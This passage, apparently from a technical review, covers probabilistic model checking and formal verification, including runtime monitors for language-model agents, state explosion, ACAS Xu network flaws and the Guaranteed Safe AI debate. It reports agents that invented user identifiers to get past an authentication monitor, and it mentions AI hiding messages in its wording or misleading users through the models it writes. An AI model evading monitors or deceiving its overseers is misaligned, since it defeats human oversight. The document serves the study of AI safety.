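A language model chooses its next action from the whole conversation so far, while ProbGuard's chain uses only the current answers to a few yes-or-no questions. Suppose that half the times the drone leaves its corridor, it is avoiding an obstacle, and 1 per cent of these cases end in a crash. The other half of the time it has lost track of its position, and 30 per cent end in a crash. A chain with a single "outside" state gives a crash probability of 15.5 per cent for both, which is a false alarm in the first case and an underestimate in the second.

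The engineer can add a predicate for whether the drone knows its position. But each new predicate can double the number of states, so ten predicates allow 1,024, far too many to estimate from 30 runs. Even with a few states, 30 runs are too few, because Wang and colleagues' analysis requires at least 185 for an error of at most 0.1. For language-model agents, the missing information may also be something no predicate captures, such as a misunderstanding earlier in the conversation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a poor choice of predicates can bias the predictions, and that their statistical guarantees don't cover this bias.

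An engineer can test whether the chain needs more memory by splitting the records according to what happened earlier. If the drone returns to the corridor much less often on its second excursion than on its first, the chain needs a separate state for each excursion. A chain that fails this test can still be useful if its alarms separate safe from unsafe runs on new data. The engineer should then set the alarm threshold using the measured rate of false alarms rather than take the chain's probability at face value.

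#### When the agent's behaviour changes

ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and doesn't update it. If a new version of the language model, a new prompt or a new kind of task changes the agent's behaviour, the monitor keeps giving the old probabilities. Suppose a software update raises the drone's crash probability outside the corridor from 0.1 to 0.4. The monitor still reports a 0.87 probability of staying safe there, which is above a threshold of 0.8, so it gives no warning.

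Common, harmless transitions can reveal some changes much sooner than crashes, which would be an expensive way to find out. In the learned chain, the drone leaves the corridor 9 times in 40. If it leaves 20 times in the next 40, the engineer should record new runs and learn the chain again, because the probability of a count that high under the old chain is less than one in a thousand. This check would miss an update that changed only what happens outside the corridor. It is safer to treat every new version of the agent as a new system, and to keep the old alarm thresholds only after testing them on new runs.

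## Models too large to check directly

Adding a second robot to a model multiplies the number of states. A robot on a grid of n cells with b battery levels has nb possible states. The state of a team records the cell and battery level of every robot, so k robots have (nb)ᵏ states. These are the numbers for 100 cells and 10 battery levels, for a computer that updates 100 million states per second:

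| Robots | States | Memory at 8 bytes per state | Time to update every state once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁶ | 8 megabytes | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 10¹² | 8 terabytes | 2.8 hours |
| 6 | 10¹⁸ | 8 million terabytes | 317 years |

Value iteration may need thousands of updates. Rapid growth in the number of states is known as state explosion, and a long requirement can cause it too. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairness requirement that PRISM once translated into an automaton with four states. Two such requirements together needed over ten thousand states, and PRISM did not finish translating three in a week. Better translation methods have since largely solved that problem, but there is no equally general solution for large systems.

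Sometimes an engineer can leave out part of the system, as Jansen and colleagues did with the dots in Pac-Man. Otherwise, several methods can shrink the model or avoid building all of it, and each relies on a particular kind of structure in the model.

### Merging states that behave alike

Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and the same choices and if, for each choice, both have the same probability of moving to any given group of bisimilar states. Merging them does not change any result. When Volk and colleagues merged bisimilar states in the orchard game, the number of states fell by 95 per cent, probably because the four kinds of fruit are interchangeable.

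If the six robots are identical, states that differ only in which robot is where can be merged. There are 720 ways to order six robots, so merging leaves about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ states, which is still far too many. If one robot has a special role, only the other five are interchangeable, and merging reduces the number of states at most 120-fold.

### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram stores a set of states, or a table of transition probabilities, without listing every entry. Each state is encoded as a string of bits. The diagram is a graph in which each node tests one bit, and following the tests leads to the value for that state. The graph stores identical parts only once.

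Testing that a robot's four-bit battery level isn't zero takes four nodes, so 24 nodes can represent the set of states in which none of the six robots has an empty battery. This set contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ states. For the orchard game, Storm stores 44,954 transitions in a diagram with 946 nodes.

The order of the tests can greatly affect the diagram's size. A diagram that checks whether two robots are in the same cell needs 21 nodes if it compares their seven-bit cell numbers one bit at a time. If it tests all of one number's bits before the other's, it needs a separate branch for every possible first number, and 381 nodes in total.

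Decision diagrams work well for models with a regular structure. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a study of the Bluetooth protocol that built and analysed several Markov chains with more than 10¹⁰ states each. A map on which every corridor has its own probability of being blocked has much less repetition. The results can also be less regular than the model. If almost every state has a different probability of success, storing these probabilities in a diagram saves no memory. A program can keep them in an ordinary array instead, but the array needs memory for one number per state.

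### Exploring only part of the model

Suppose the drone enters an emergency mode on one delivery in 10,000, and this mode has ten million states. A model checker can skip all of them by assuming only that the probability of success from there is between 0 and 1. This leaves an uncertainty of at most 0.0001 in the overall probability of success.

Partial exploration applies this idea throughout a model. The program starts with bounds of 0 and 1 for every state whose outcome is unknown. It simulates runs, favouring actions with high upper bounds, and updates the bounds along each run. It can leave some actions almost entirely unexplored. If a third route begins with a 20 per cent risk of a crash, its upper bound is 0.8, so the program can skip the rest of that route once it has established that the long route achieves 0.95.

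Partial exploration saves little if runs spread evenly over the whole model. The 2023 edition of QComp, a competition between verification tools, tested the partial-exploration tool PET on long-run average rewards. The tool Storm was faster than PET on 19 of the 20 problems. The exception was an MDP with 119,305 states, where PET explored only a small part and took 41.5 seconds, slightly less than Storm. On a consensus protocol with 104,576 states, PET took 75 minutes and Storm took five seconds.

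Partial exploration can also fail when the event being checked is rare. An uncertainty of 0.0001 is harmless for a success probability of 0.95 but too large for checking that crashes happen less than once in a million flights. The tool Ragtimer searches for paths to a rare event in a chemical reaction network and adds up their probabilities to get a lower bound. In one QComp problem, it found a bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ for a true probability of 3.06 × 10⁻⁷. In another, the bound was 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁸, about 60 billion times smaller than the true probability.

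#### Making rare events more common

If the model has no choices, simulation can estimate the probability of rare events by importance sampling. Suppose a drone crashes with probability 10⁻⁶. The program simulates it with a crash probability of 0.1 and counts each crash as 10⁻⁵ of a crash. A good estimate then needs far fewer runs, provided the program makes the right steps more likely.

In a QComp problem about queues, the tool DFTRES took one minute to estimate a probability of 9.23 × 10⁻¹⁰ to within 0.1 per cent. For a different question about the same queues, where the true probability was 9.0 × 10⁻⁸, its estimate after 30 minutes was 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, about a seventh of the true value. The 95 per cent confidence interval did not contain the true value, so an engineer using only this tool would have had no warning of the error.

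### Abstraction as a game

An abstraction merges states even if they behave differently, so its results are bounds instead of exact values. Suppose the drone's battery has ten levels. The long route needs at least four units of charge and the short route at least two, and a drone that sets off with too little charge crashes. With enough charge, the routes succeed with probabilities 0.95 and 8/9, as before. Aborted take-offs use no charge.

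If a program merges all ten battery levels at the depot into a single state, that state no longer shows which level the drone has. The program therefore treats the choice of route as part of a turn-based game. One player picks the battery level, and the drone, as the other player, then picks the best route for that level. The value of the game is a lower bound on the drone's best probability of success if the first player works against the drone, and an upper bound if the first player helps it.

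Where the bounds are too far apart, the program splits the merged state and solves the game again:

| Groups of battery levels | Bounds for each group |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 to 0.95 |
| 1–3 and 4–10 | 0 to 0.889; exactly 0.95 |
| 1, 2–3 and 4–10 | exactly 0; exactly 0.889; exactly 0.95 |

Three groups are enough to give the exact answer for all ten levels.

In an ordinary MDP, the same player would make both choices. The lower bound for levels 4–10 would then be only 8/9, because a player working against the drone would also choose the drone's route. Splitting the group further would not narrow the gap, because it comes from the drone's own choice.

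Abstraction helps only if the states can be merged into a few groups. Even if three battery groups were enough everywhere, the six robots would still have (100 × 3)⁶ states, or about 7 × 10¹⁴, so the program would have to merge cells too. If nearly every cell and battery level affects the result differently, the program keeps splitting groups until the game is almost as large as the original model. The program also has to build the game directly from the model's description, because listing all the original states first would use the memory that abstraction is meant to save.

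### Checking components separately

In compositional checking, an engineer proves a property of each component and combines the proofs, without building the whole model. This is difficult when a component is safe only if its surroundings behave in certain ways.

Suppose a weather station warns the drone of gusts. The drone lands in time if it gets a warning, but crashes with probability 0.1 if a gust arrives without one. The engineer wants to show that the probability of a crash is at most 0.02 on a flight with at most one gust. Checking the drone alone gives an upper bound of 0.1, because in the worst case no warning comes.

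Let A be the assumption "a gust arrives without a warning with probability at most 0.2", and let G be the guarantee "the drone crashes with probability at most 0.02". The proof rule is:

```
station ⊨ A
drone ⊨ A → G
---------------------
station ∥ drone ⊨ G
```

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and ∥ means that the components run together, taking shared actions jointly and all others separately. If both statements above the line are true, so is the one below it.

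1. The model checker analyses the station alone. Suppose its highest probability of missing a gust is 0.15. Since this is below 0.2, the station satisfies A.
2. The model checker analyses the drone alone, treating warnings and gusts as nondeterministic. It looks for a strategy that satisfies A but violates G. If a gust arrives without a warning with probability w, the drone crashes with probability 0.1w. When w is at most 0.2, this is at most 0.02, so no such strategy exists.
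3. By the rule, the combined system satisfies G.

The check in step 2 is a multi-objective problem, which existing tools can solve. The check must include strategies that stop partway, because the station may never offer an action that the drone is waiting for. If each component has 10,000 states, the combined model can have 100 million, while each separate check needs only a small multiple of 10,000 states.

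This version of the rule is for safety requirements, which a run can violate in finitely many steps. Another version, for requirements such as "the drone eventually delivers", assumes that neither component is ignored forever. Mertens and colleagues also describe a circular rule for components that depend on each other. If the station could give warnings only to a drone that reported its position, the engineer would prove that the drone reports often enough, that the station then gives enough warnings, and that the drone is safe with those warnings.

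Finding a good assumption is the hard part. If the engineer had chosen 0.1 instead of 0.2, the station would have failed its check, and with 0.3 the drone would have failed. Neither failure would mean the system is unsafe. Some assumptions are also hard to write as a formula. Another kind of rule uses an automaton, ideally a small one, as the assumption. For every requirement the system meets, some automaton makes the proof work, but it may have to be as complicated as the component it replaces.

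#### Parameters and ranges

In 2025 Mertens and colleagues extended these rules to parametric models. Each check holds for a set of parameter values, and the conclusion holds for the values in both sets. Suppose the station misses a gust with unknown probability m, and an unwarned drone crashes with unknown probability c. Under the same assumption, the station passes its check for m up to 0.2 and the drone passes for c up to 0.1, so the system is safe when m and c are both within these limits.

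The combined system is in fact safe whenever mc is at most 0.02, which includes m = 0.4 and c = 0.05. To cover this case, the engineer would have to repeat the proof with an assumption of 0.4. In an example by Mertens and colleagues, a requirement holds whenever one parameter is at most 1/9, whatever the value of the other, but the rule proves it only up to 0.1.

They also prove a monotonicity rule: if raising a parameter never increases the probability of success in any component, then raising it never increases that probability in the combined system. An engineer can then find the worst case by checking only the parameter's highest value.

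Their 2026 paper considers models with probability ranges, from which nature picks the values. The rules still work if nature's choices can depend on the past and every set of possible distributions is convex, meaning it includes all mixtures of its members. Running two components together can produce a set that isn't convex, so their method adds the missing mixtures.

The basic rule can fail if nature has to fix its choices in advance. In the station's own model, nature then picks one probability of missing a gust for each station state. In the combined model, nature can also vary that probability with the drone's position, a case the separate check did not cover.

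Multiplying the ends of probability ranges, a common shortcut for combining them, can also introduce dependence between components that should be independent. Suppose two independent motors each fail with probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The shortcut gives a range of 0.01 to 0.09 for both failing, and 0.07 to 0.27 for only the left or only the right one failing. These ranges allow a probability of 0.09 for both failing and 0.07 for each failing alone. Each motor would then fail with probability 0.16, but independent motors with that failure rate would both fail with probability only about 0.026. The basic rule does not carry over directly to models built this way.

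These extensions are theoretical. The evidence that compositional checking is practical comes from earlier case studies by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in which all the probabilities were known.

### What current tools can handle

For Markov chains and MDPs without hidden information, memory is often the main limit. QComp's organisers tried to build the full state space of 229 standard benchmarks on a computer with 128 GB of memory. No tool built 25 of them within 30 minutes. Storm's ordinary engine, which lists states one by one, built 202 of the other 204. Storm can also build a decision diagram first, but this was faster only for some of the largest models and ran out of memory on four benchmarks. An experimental multi-core engine in the tool Momba was on average nine times as fast as its single-core version.

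Once a model of moderate size is in memory, solving it is usually quick. Storm solves the orchard game, which has 22,469 states, in 0.015 seconds with value iteration and 0.24 seconds with policy iteration. In QComp, it computed a long-run average for an MDP with 284,446 states in 1.3 seconds.

Answers to multi-objective queries were less reliable. Three tools using the same basic method answered 46 of these queries. For 12 of them, the tools disagreed about whether a strategy could meet all the requirements, and Andriushchenko and colleagues could not easily tell which answer was right.

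Tools can check turn-based games with millions of states, but the time they take depends heavily on the game's structure. In these results, each tool had ten minutes, one processor core and 8 GB of memory. Tempest extends Storm to games.

| Game | States | PRISM-games, states listed | PRISM-games, decision diagrams | Tempest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe navigation, larger version | 17,052,941 | out of time | 111 s | out of time |
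| investors | 14,569,251 | out of memory | 63 s | 171 s |
| avoidance on a 20 × 20 grid | 1,436,404 | out of time | 241 s | 13 s |
| many end components | 75,002 | out of time | out of time | 99 s |

Decision diagrams solved a game with 17 million states but not the one with 75,002. All of these times are for ordinary value iteration, which can stop too early. None of the methods with guaranteed accuracy solved either of the two largest games, but PET solved a version of the investors game with four million states in 153 seconds. Concurrent games take more computation, especially when the players have separate goals.

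Partially observable models become too hard to check at smaller sizes than other models, often with only tens or hundreds of states, because even a small model can have infinitely many beliefs. With an hour and 32 GB of memory, PRISM failed on a grid of side 4 when it used more than 11 subdivisions for its grid of beliefs. Storm ran out of memory above five subdivisions on a refuelling problem with a grid of side 10. PAYNT quickly found good controllers with few memory nodes for another grid of side 4, but timed out when searching for controllers with more than five.

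These results date from 2023. The newer method of Ho and colleagues works on some models with thousands of states, but not on others of the same size. An engineer with a large partially observable model should therefore expect to check one particular controller instead of finding the best one. Fixing the controller reduces the model to an ordinary Markov chain.

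## What a verified probability does and does not guarantee

When a model checker reports that the drone's long route succeeds with probability 0.95, it has established a fact about a table with five states. To conclude that a real drone will complete about 95 flights in 100, an engineer needs four premises:

1. The model covers everything that the drone and its surroundings can do.
2. The property describes the harm that the engineer wants to avoid.
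3. An opponent can make only the moves in the model.
4. The computation is correct.

Mathematics and careful programming can settle the fourth. Evidence for the other three has to come from outside the model.

### Behaviour missing from the model

Suppose a builder puts up a crane beside the last leg of the long route, raising the crash probability there from 0.05 to 0.3. The long route now succeeds with probability 0.7, but the model checker still returns 0.95.

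The usual defence against an inaccurate model is to use ranges instead of exact probabilities and to compare the model with what happens in service. But if a crane raises the probability of a crash to 0.3, a range of 0.02 to 0.08 estimated before the crane went up doesn't contain the new value. Ranges also don't help when the engineer has left out an outcome altogether, such as the drone knocking the crane's load into the street. Comparison with real flights does reveal the crane's effect, but only after the operator has lost several drones. Under the old model, three or more crashes in ten flights would happen only about 1 per cent of the time, so three crashes would be good evidence that something has changed.

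Aircraft collision avoidance offers a documented mismatch between the model that was checked and a later version of the system. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, whose variant ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft when to turn. Its designers computed the advice from MDPs and stored it in a large table. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) mentions that von Essen and Giannakopoulou used probabilistic model checking on a similar MDP to find the probabilities of various unfavourable events. Other researchers then compressed the ACAS Xu table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks. A result about the MDP doesn't cover errors that the compression introduced.

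Many researchers analysed the networks themselves, but mostly one decision at a time. They typically checked that the network commands a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network can pass this check and still steer the aircraft into a collision a minute later, because the check leaves out how the aircraft moves and what the network commands next.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the whole loop by working backwards from collisions:

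1. They divided all collision states, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, into small groups by position, speed and heading.
2. For each group and each possible last command, they computed every state one second earlier from which that command leads into the group.
3. They rounded these earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on the grid points, and kept the states where a network really would give that command.
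4. They repeated this, second by second, until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. The second outcome is a complete path from a normal start to a collision.
5. Rounding can create false paths, so they refined the grid until they found collisions that also occurred with the original networks, without rounding.

Such collisions occurred even in a model with perfect sensors, instant compliance with every command, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Sensor noise and pilot delay therefore can't explain them. The networks were an early prototype, so the result is not evidence about aircraft in service. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, the rounded system was provably safe.

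This mismatch was discovered without flying an aircraft because the missing part, the aircraft's motion, was easy to model. Robots in buildings are harder to model. The longest run of the STRANDS robots ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, which cannot be predicted from a map of corridors and travel times.

### Properties that miss the harm

The query for the drone's long route was P=? [F goal]. If the drone lands on a person standing at the goal, the flight still satisfies F goal. Correcting a property often means extending the model too. For example, the engineer can add the requirement G ¬injury, but the model then needs states that record where people are.

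One standard property for the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu requires that the advice "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score when an intruder is far away and much slower. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate it. A violation means that the network ranks its options wrongly, which may or may not lead to a collision. A single counterexample also doesn't show how common the fault is. For one network, the researchers estimated that at least 23,547 inputs violate the property, with inputs specified to three decimal places. Finding out how often an aircraft would meet these inputs requires a probabilistic model of encounters.

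Engineers usually test a property by looking at runs that satisfy it and runs that violate it. This reveals, for example, that G ¬crash holds for a drone that never takes off, but it is much less likely to reveal a harm nobody has thought of.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. Part of the argument is a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. This part seems weaker, because programs routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems. More computing time also would not have helped the drone's engineer, who forgot about bystanders.

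### Opponents with other moves

Lygeros and Lynch analysed how TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, resolves conflicts between two aircraft that both carry it. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* criticises that work for assuming that the two aircraft will eventually receive opposite advice. If both receive advice to climb because of a fault, the analysis no longer applies.

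The usual defence is to model the adversary as a player in a game and give it more freedom. But an intruder that can fly at any speed and turn instantly can always cause a collision, so the engineer has to limit how it moves and find evidence for that limit. A strict limit matters less when looking for faults than when proving safety. Bak and Tran's straight-flying intruder was enough to show that the networks were unsafe, since a real intruder can also fly straight, but a proof of safety against the same intruder would not cover one that turns.

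The system under control can also be the opponent. Dantas and colleagues describe how the transaction agents mentioned earlier tried to get round their monitor by inventing user identifiers to pass authentication. When the monitor caught an invented identifier, the agent tried another, and the task made no progress. The agents were trying to finish the task in a way the designers had not planned for, and had no hostile goal.

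### Errors in the computation

Value iteration can stop too early and return a wrong probability, but certificates and verified solvers now catch most such errors. Even a correct proof may apply to something slightly different from what runs. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes an example from ACAS X, which researchers had proved prevents collisions under certain assumptions, such as one about the pilot's reaction time. The proof depends on a formula for when an advisory will remain safe without further advice. A controller must evaluate this formula quickly, so the researchers wrote a faster version and transferred the proof to it by hand. A mistake in the transfer would have left the controller using an unproved formula. Machine-checked transfers can remove this risk, but the guarantee still depends on the assumption about the pilot.

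### Small probabilities need strong premises

Suppose the model gives a crash probability v, the engineer thinks there is a probability q that one of the premises is false, and in that case the crash probability is w. The overall crash probability is

(1 − q)v + qw.

For the drone's long route, the verified crash probability v is 0.05. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an unnoticed crane, which would raise the crash probability to 0.3, the overall crash probability is 0.0525, so v is still a good guide.

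Suppose the model of an airliner gives a crash probability of one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model contains an error and the true probability is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about 11 in a million. Redesigning the aircraft so that the model gives one in a billion would lower this only to about 10 in a million. For very rare failures, almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the model's premises are wrong, and a more exact computation hardly changes it.

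### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending guarantees of this kind to AI systems in general, especially highly autonomous ones. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. For the drone, these would be the MDP, the formula and a model checker that outputs certificates.

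The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because it only proposes plans. A much simpler program, often called a gatekeeper, allows a plan only if it comes with a valid proof.

#### The case against

Critics mostly attack the first premise. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules from which to derive such proofs. One disputed example is a DNA synthesizer with a proof that it cannot produce anything dangerous. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body.

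Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that the function of about 40 per cent of human RNA is unknown. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that doing so can replace other work on AI safety.

#### Bounds instead of exact predictions

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a world model only has to allow for everything that might really happen, so it doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model can correctly bound a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Interval MDPs apply the same idea by replacing a single probability with a range.

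This works well for some questions about people. Suppose the drone's final descent takes four seconds. Nobody has ever run faster than about 12.5 metres per second, so if the drone descends only when nobody is within 50 metres, no runner can reach the landing pad in time. The engineer doesn't need a theory of what people want. A cyclist going downhill could still reach the pad, so the engineer should also put up a fence. Under this rule, the drone often waits when it could have landed safely.

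For viruses, Ammann proposes comparing every protein that a virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling whether any pair would let the virus in. This would require modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body, though it would also reject some useful gene therapies. The reply doesn't fully answer Hatfield-Dodds, because reliably bounding how proteins interact is a hard problem in chemistry.

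Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the original proposal, gives a simpler answer in a comment on Ammann's reply. The DNA machine could accept only sequences from a list approved by a biosafety board. An engineer can plausibly prove that a machine follows a list. The proof would not show that the sequences on the list are safe, so that assurance would have to come from the board's judgement.

#### Short horizons and backup controllers

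Ammann also argues that guarantees over a short time can be enough. Suppose an AI flies the drone, and a simple backup program can land it safely from most positions. Before each step, a gatekeeper program checks that the backup could still land the drone afterwards. If not, the backup takes over. Each check covers only a step or two, but the drone stays safe indefinitely because it never enters a position from which the backup can't recover. A shield that only checks for danger in the next few steps doesn't guarantee this. The method does require a backup that works, which is easier to find for a drone than for an AI that advises governments.

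A further safeguard is a monitor that compares observations with the world model and switches to the backup if they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds objects that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This seems too strong, because engineers calculate a bridge's loads and still inspect it to test the assumptions behind the calculations. But the objection is fair when applied to the word "guaranteed", and Ammann says the approach doesn't promise 100 per cent safety.

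#### People and open environments

There is no known limit, comparable to a limit on running speed, on what a person might do after reading a message from an AI. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone could establish such a limit for human psychology. In the essay, Ammann accepts much of this point and says the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It suits areas where the science is well understood, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

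But Ammann also says that the approach is meant for AI systems that may be capable of manipulating people. The proposed solution restricts what such a system can communicate. If a task has exactly one correct answer, and the AI must prove that its answer is both correct and unique, it can only give that answer or refuse. It therefore has one bit of freedom and can't hide a message in its choice of words. For the many useful tasks that have no unique answer, Ammann suggests limiting the number of acceptable answers, which gives weaker protection.

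Open environments are a problem even for software. A commenter on Dickson's essay agrees that engineers could prove that a program does what they want. Proving that it will never harm anything else is far harder, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database on the internet. Such a proof would have to cover every system the program could reach. Omohundro proposes designing those systems so that engineers can verify them too, which would mean replacing a great deal of existing software.

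Both sides therefore agree that nobody can currently verify a general chatbot in this way. They disagree about whether the remaining areas matter enough and whether useful bounds exist there. Hatfield-Dodds calls the proposal "vaporware", asks for a demonstration, and complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility but to general AI when discussing importance.

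### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has run a programme on these ideas since mid-2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple was the first director and is now technical adviser, and Ammann has taken over as director. The original plan was to show that AI could control valuable physical systems under mathematical guarantees and so build support for requiring gatekeepers.

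The plan changed in November 2025. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were likely to gain the same abilities soon. The competition's £18 million went to open-source tools for writing and checking models and proofs. ARIA later dropped a planned call for applications to physical systems and made cybersecurity its first priority. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The targets include code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents.

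Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, attributes the changes to faster AI progress than expected and a lower chance of international agreement on gatekeepers. Neither reason is an admission that the critics are right about world models. But the programme now concentrates on software, where those critics have least to object to, because code is already a formal object and needs much less modelling than a power grid.

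In HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA invited proposals for adversarial evaluation as well as for building verified components. This helps with the third premise because testers may try moves that the provers left out.

Some earlier projects on physical systems are continuing. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before building its models, which gives an idea of how much of the work is finding out how a system behaves. The programme ends in late 2027. Unless it returns to physical systems before then, it probably won't settle the main dispute about world models.

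### What researchers have verified for language-model agents

Most of the 38 studies reviewed by Dantas and colleagues deal with narrower questions than whether an agent is safe. These are three of the stronger results:

| What researchers checked | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 18 agent workflows, before running them | 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval | works only for workflows fixed in advance |
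| order of tool calls, while the model writes them | compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | covers only the written rules, in retail and airline tasks |
| whether a plan meets a stated requirement | GPT-5 scored 96.3% on a combined measure of precision and recall | nobody verified that the formal models GPT-5 wrote had the right meaning |

The second method steers the agent to a permitted action instead of only blocking a forbidden one. GPT-5's task success rate rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent, so enforcing rules doesn't always make an agent less useful.

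No study in the review verified an agent that plans as it goes during a long task. Existing systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while a programming task can take hundreds. Checking each agent separately also doesn't rule out harm from several agents acting together. Only one of the 38 studies, the one on ProbGuard, used a probabilistic model, even though language models generate text by random sampling.

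The evidence for most of these results is thin. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of their nine main findings as "very low", usually because the finding rests on one study in a narrow setting. The study in which agents invented identifiers used two fairly small open models, and nobody has replicated its exact figures. More capable agents might give up sooner or find better ways around the monitor.

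The specification can also be wrong. In one benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid in 96.1 per cent of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8 per cent. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2 per cent. These models are old, and current ones probably do much better. The gap between valid grammar and correct meaning still matters because a model checker accepts any grammatical formula and returns a result even if the formula expresses the wrong property.

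### When AI writes the models and proofs

Until recently, formal verification was expensive mainly because experts had to write the models and proofs by hand. AI can now do much of this work, and a small program can check the proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI to get them right. Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

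None of this helps if the model is wrong. Suppose an engineer asks an AI to model the drone and prove that it crashes on fewer than 1 per cent of flights. The AI could leave out the crane, or choose a strategy in which the drone never takes off, and the proof could still be flawless. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. In an earlier essay, Ammann opposes fully automating world models because an AI could make mistakes in them or deliberately mislead its users.

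So AI largely moves the bottleneck from the fourth premise to the other three, but it can make those easier to check too. An AI could read accident reports for events missing from the model, or search for a flight that satisfies the specification but that the engineer would find unacceptable. It could also write many models that all fit the existing flight records, and the engineer could then test the cases where their predictions disagree. ARIA is funding ways for people to review models and specifications written by AI, which will matter more as these become too long for anyone to read in full.

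Some of the remaining work can't go faster, however good the AI is. If the only evidence comes from real flights, showing that a drone crashes less than once in a million flights still takes millions of flights.
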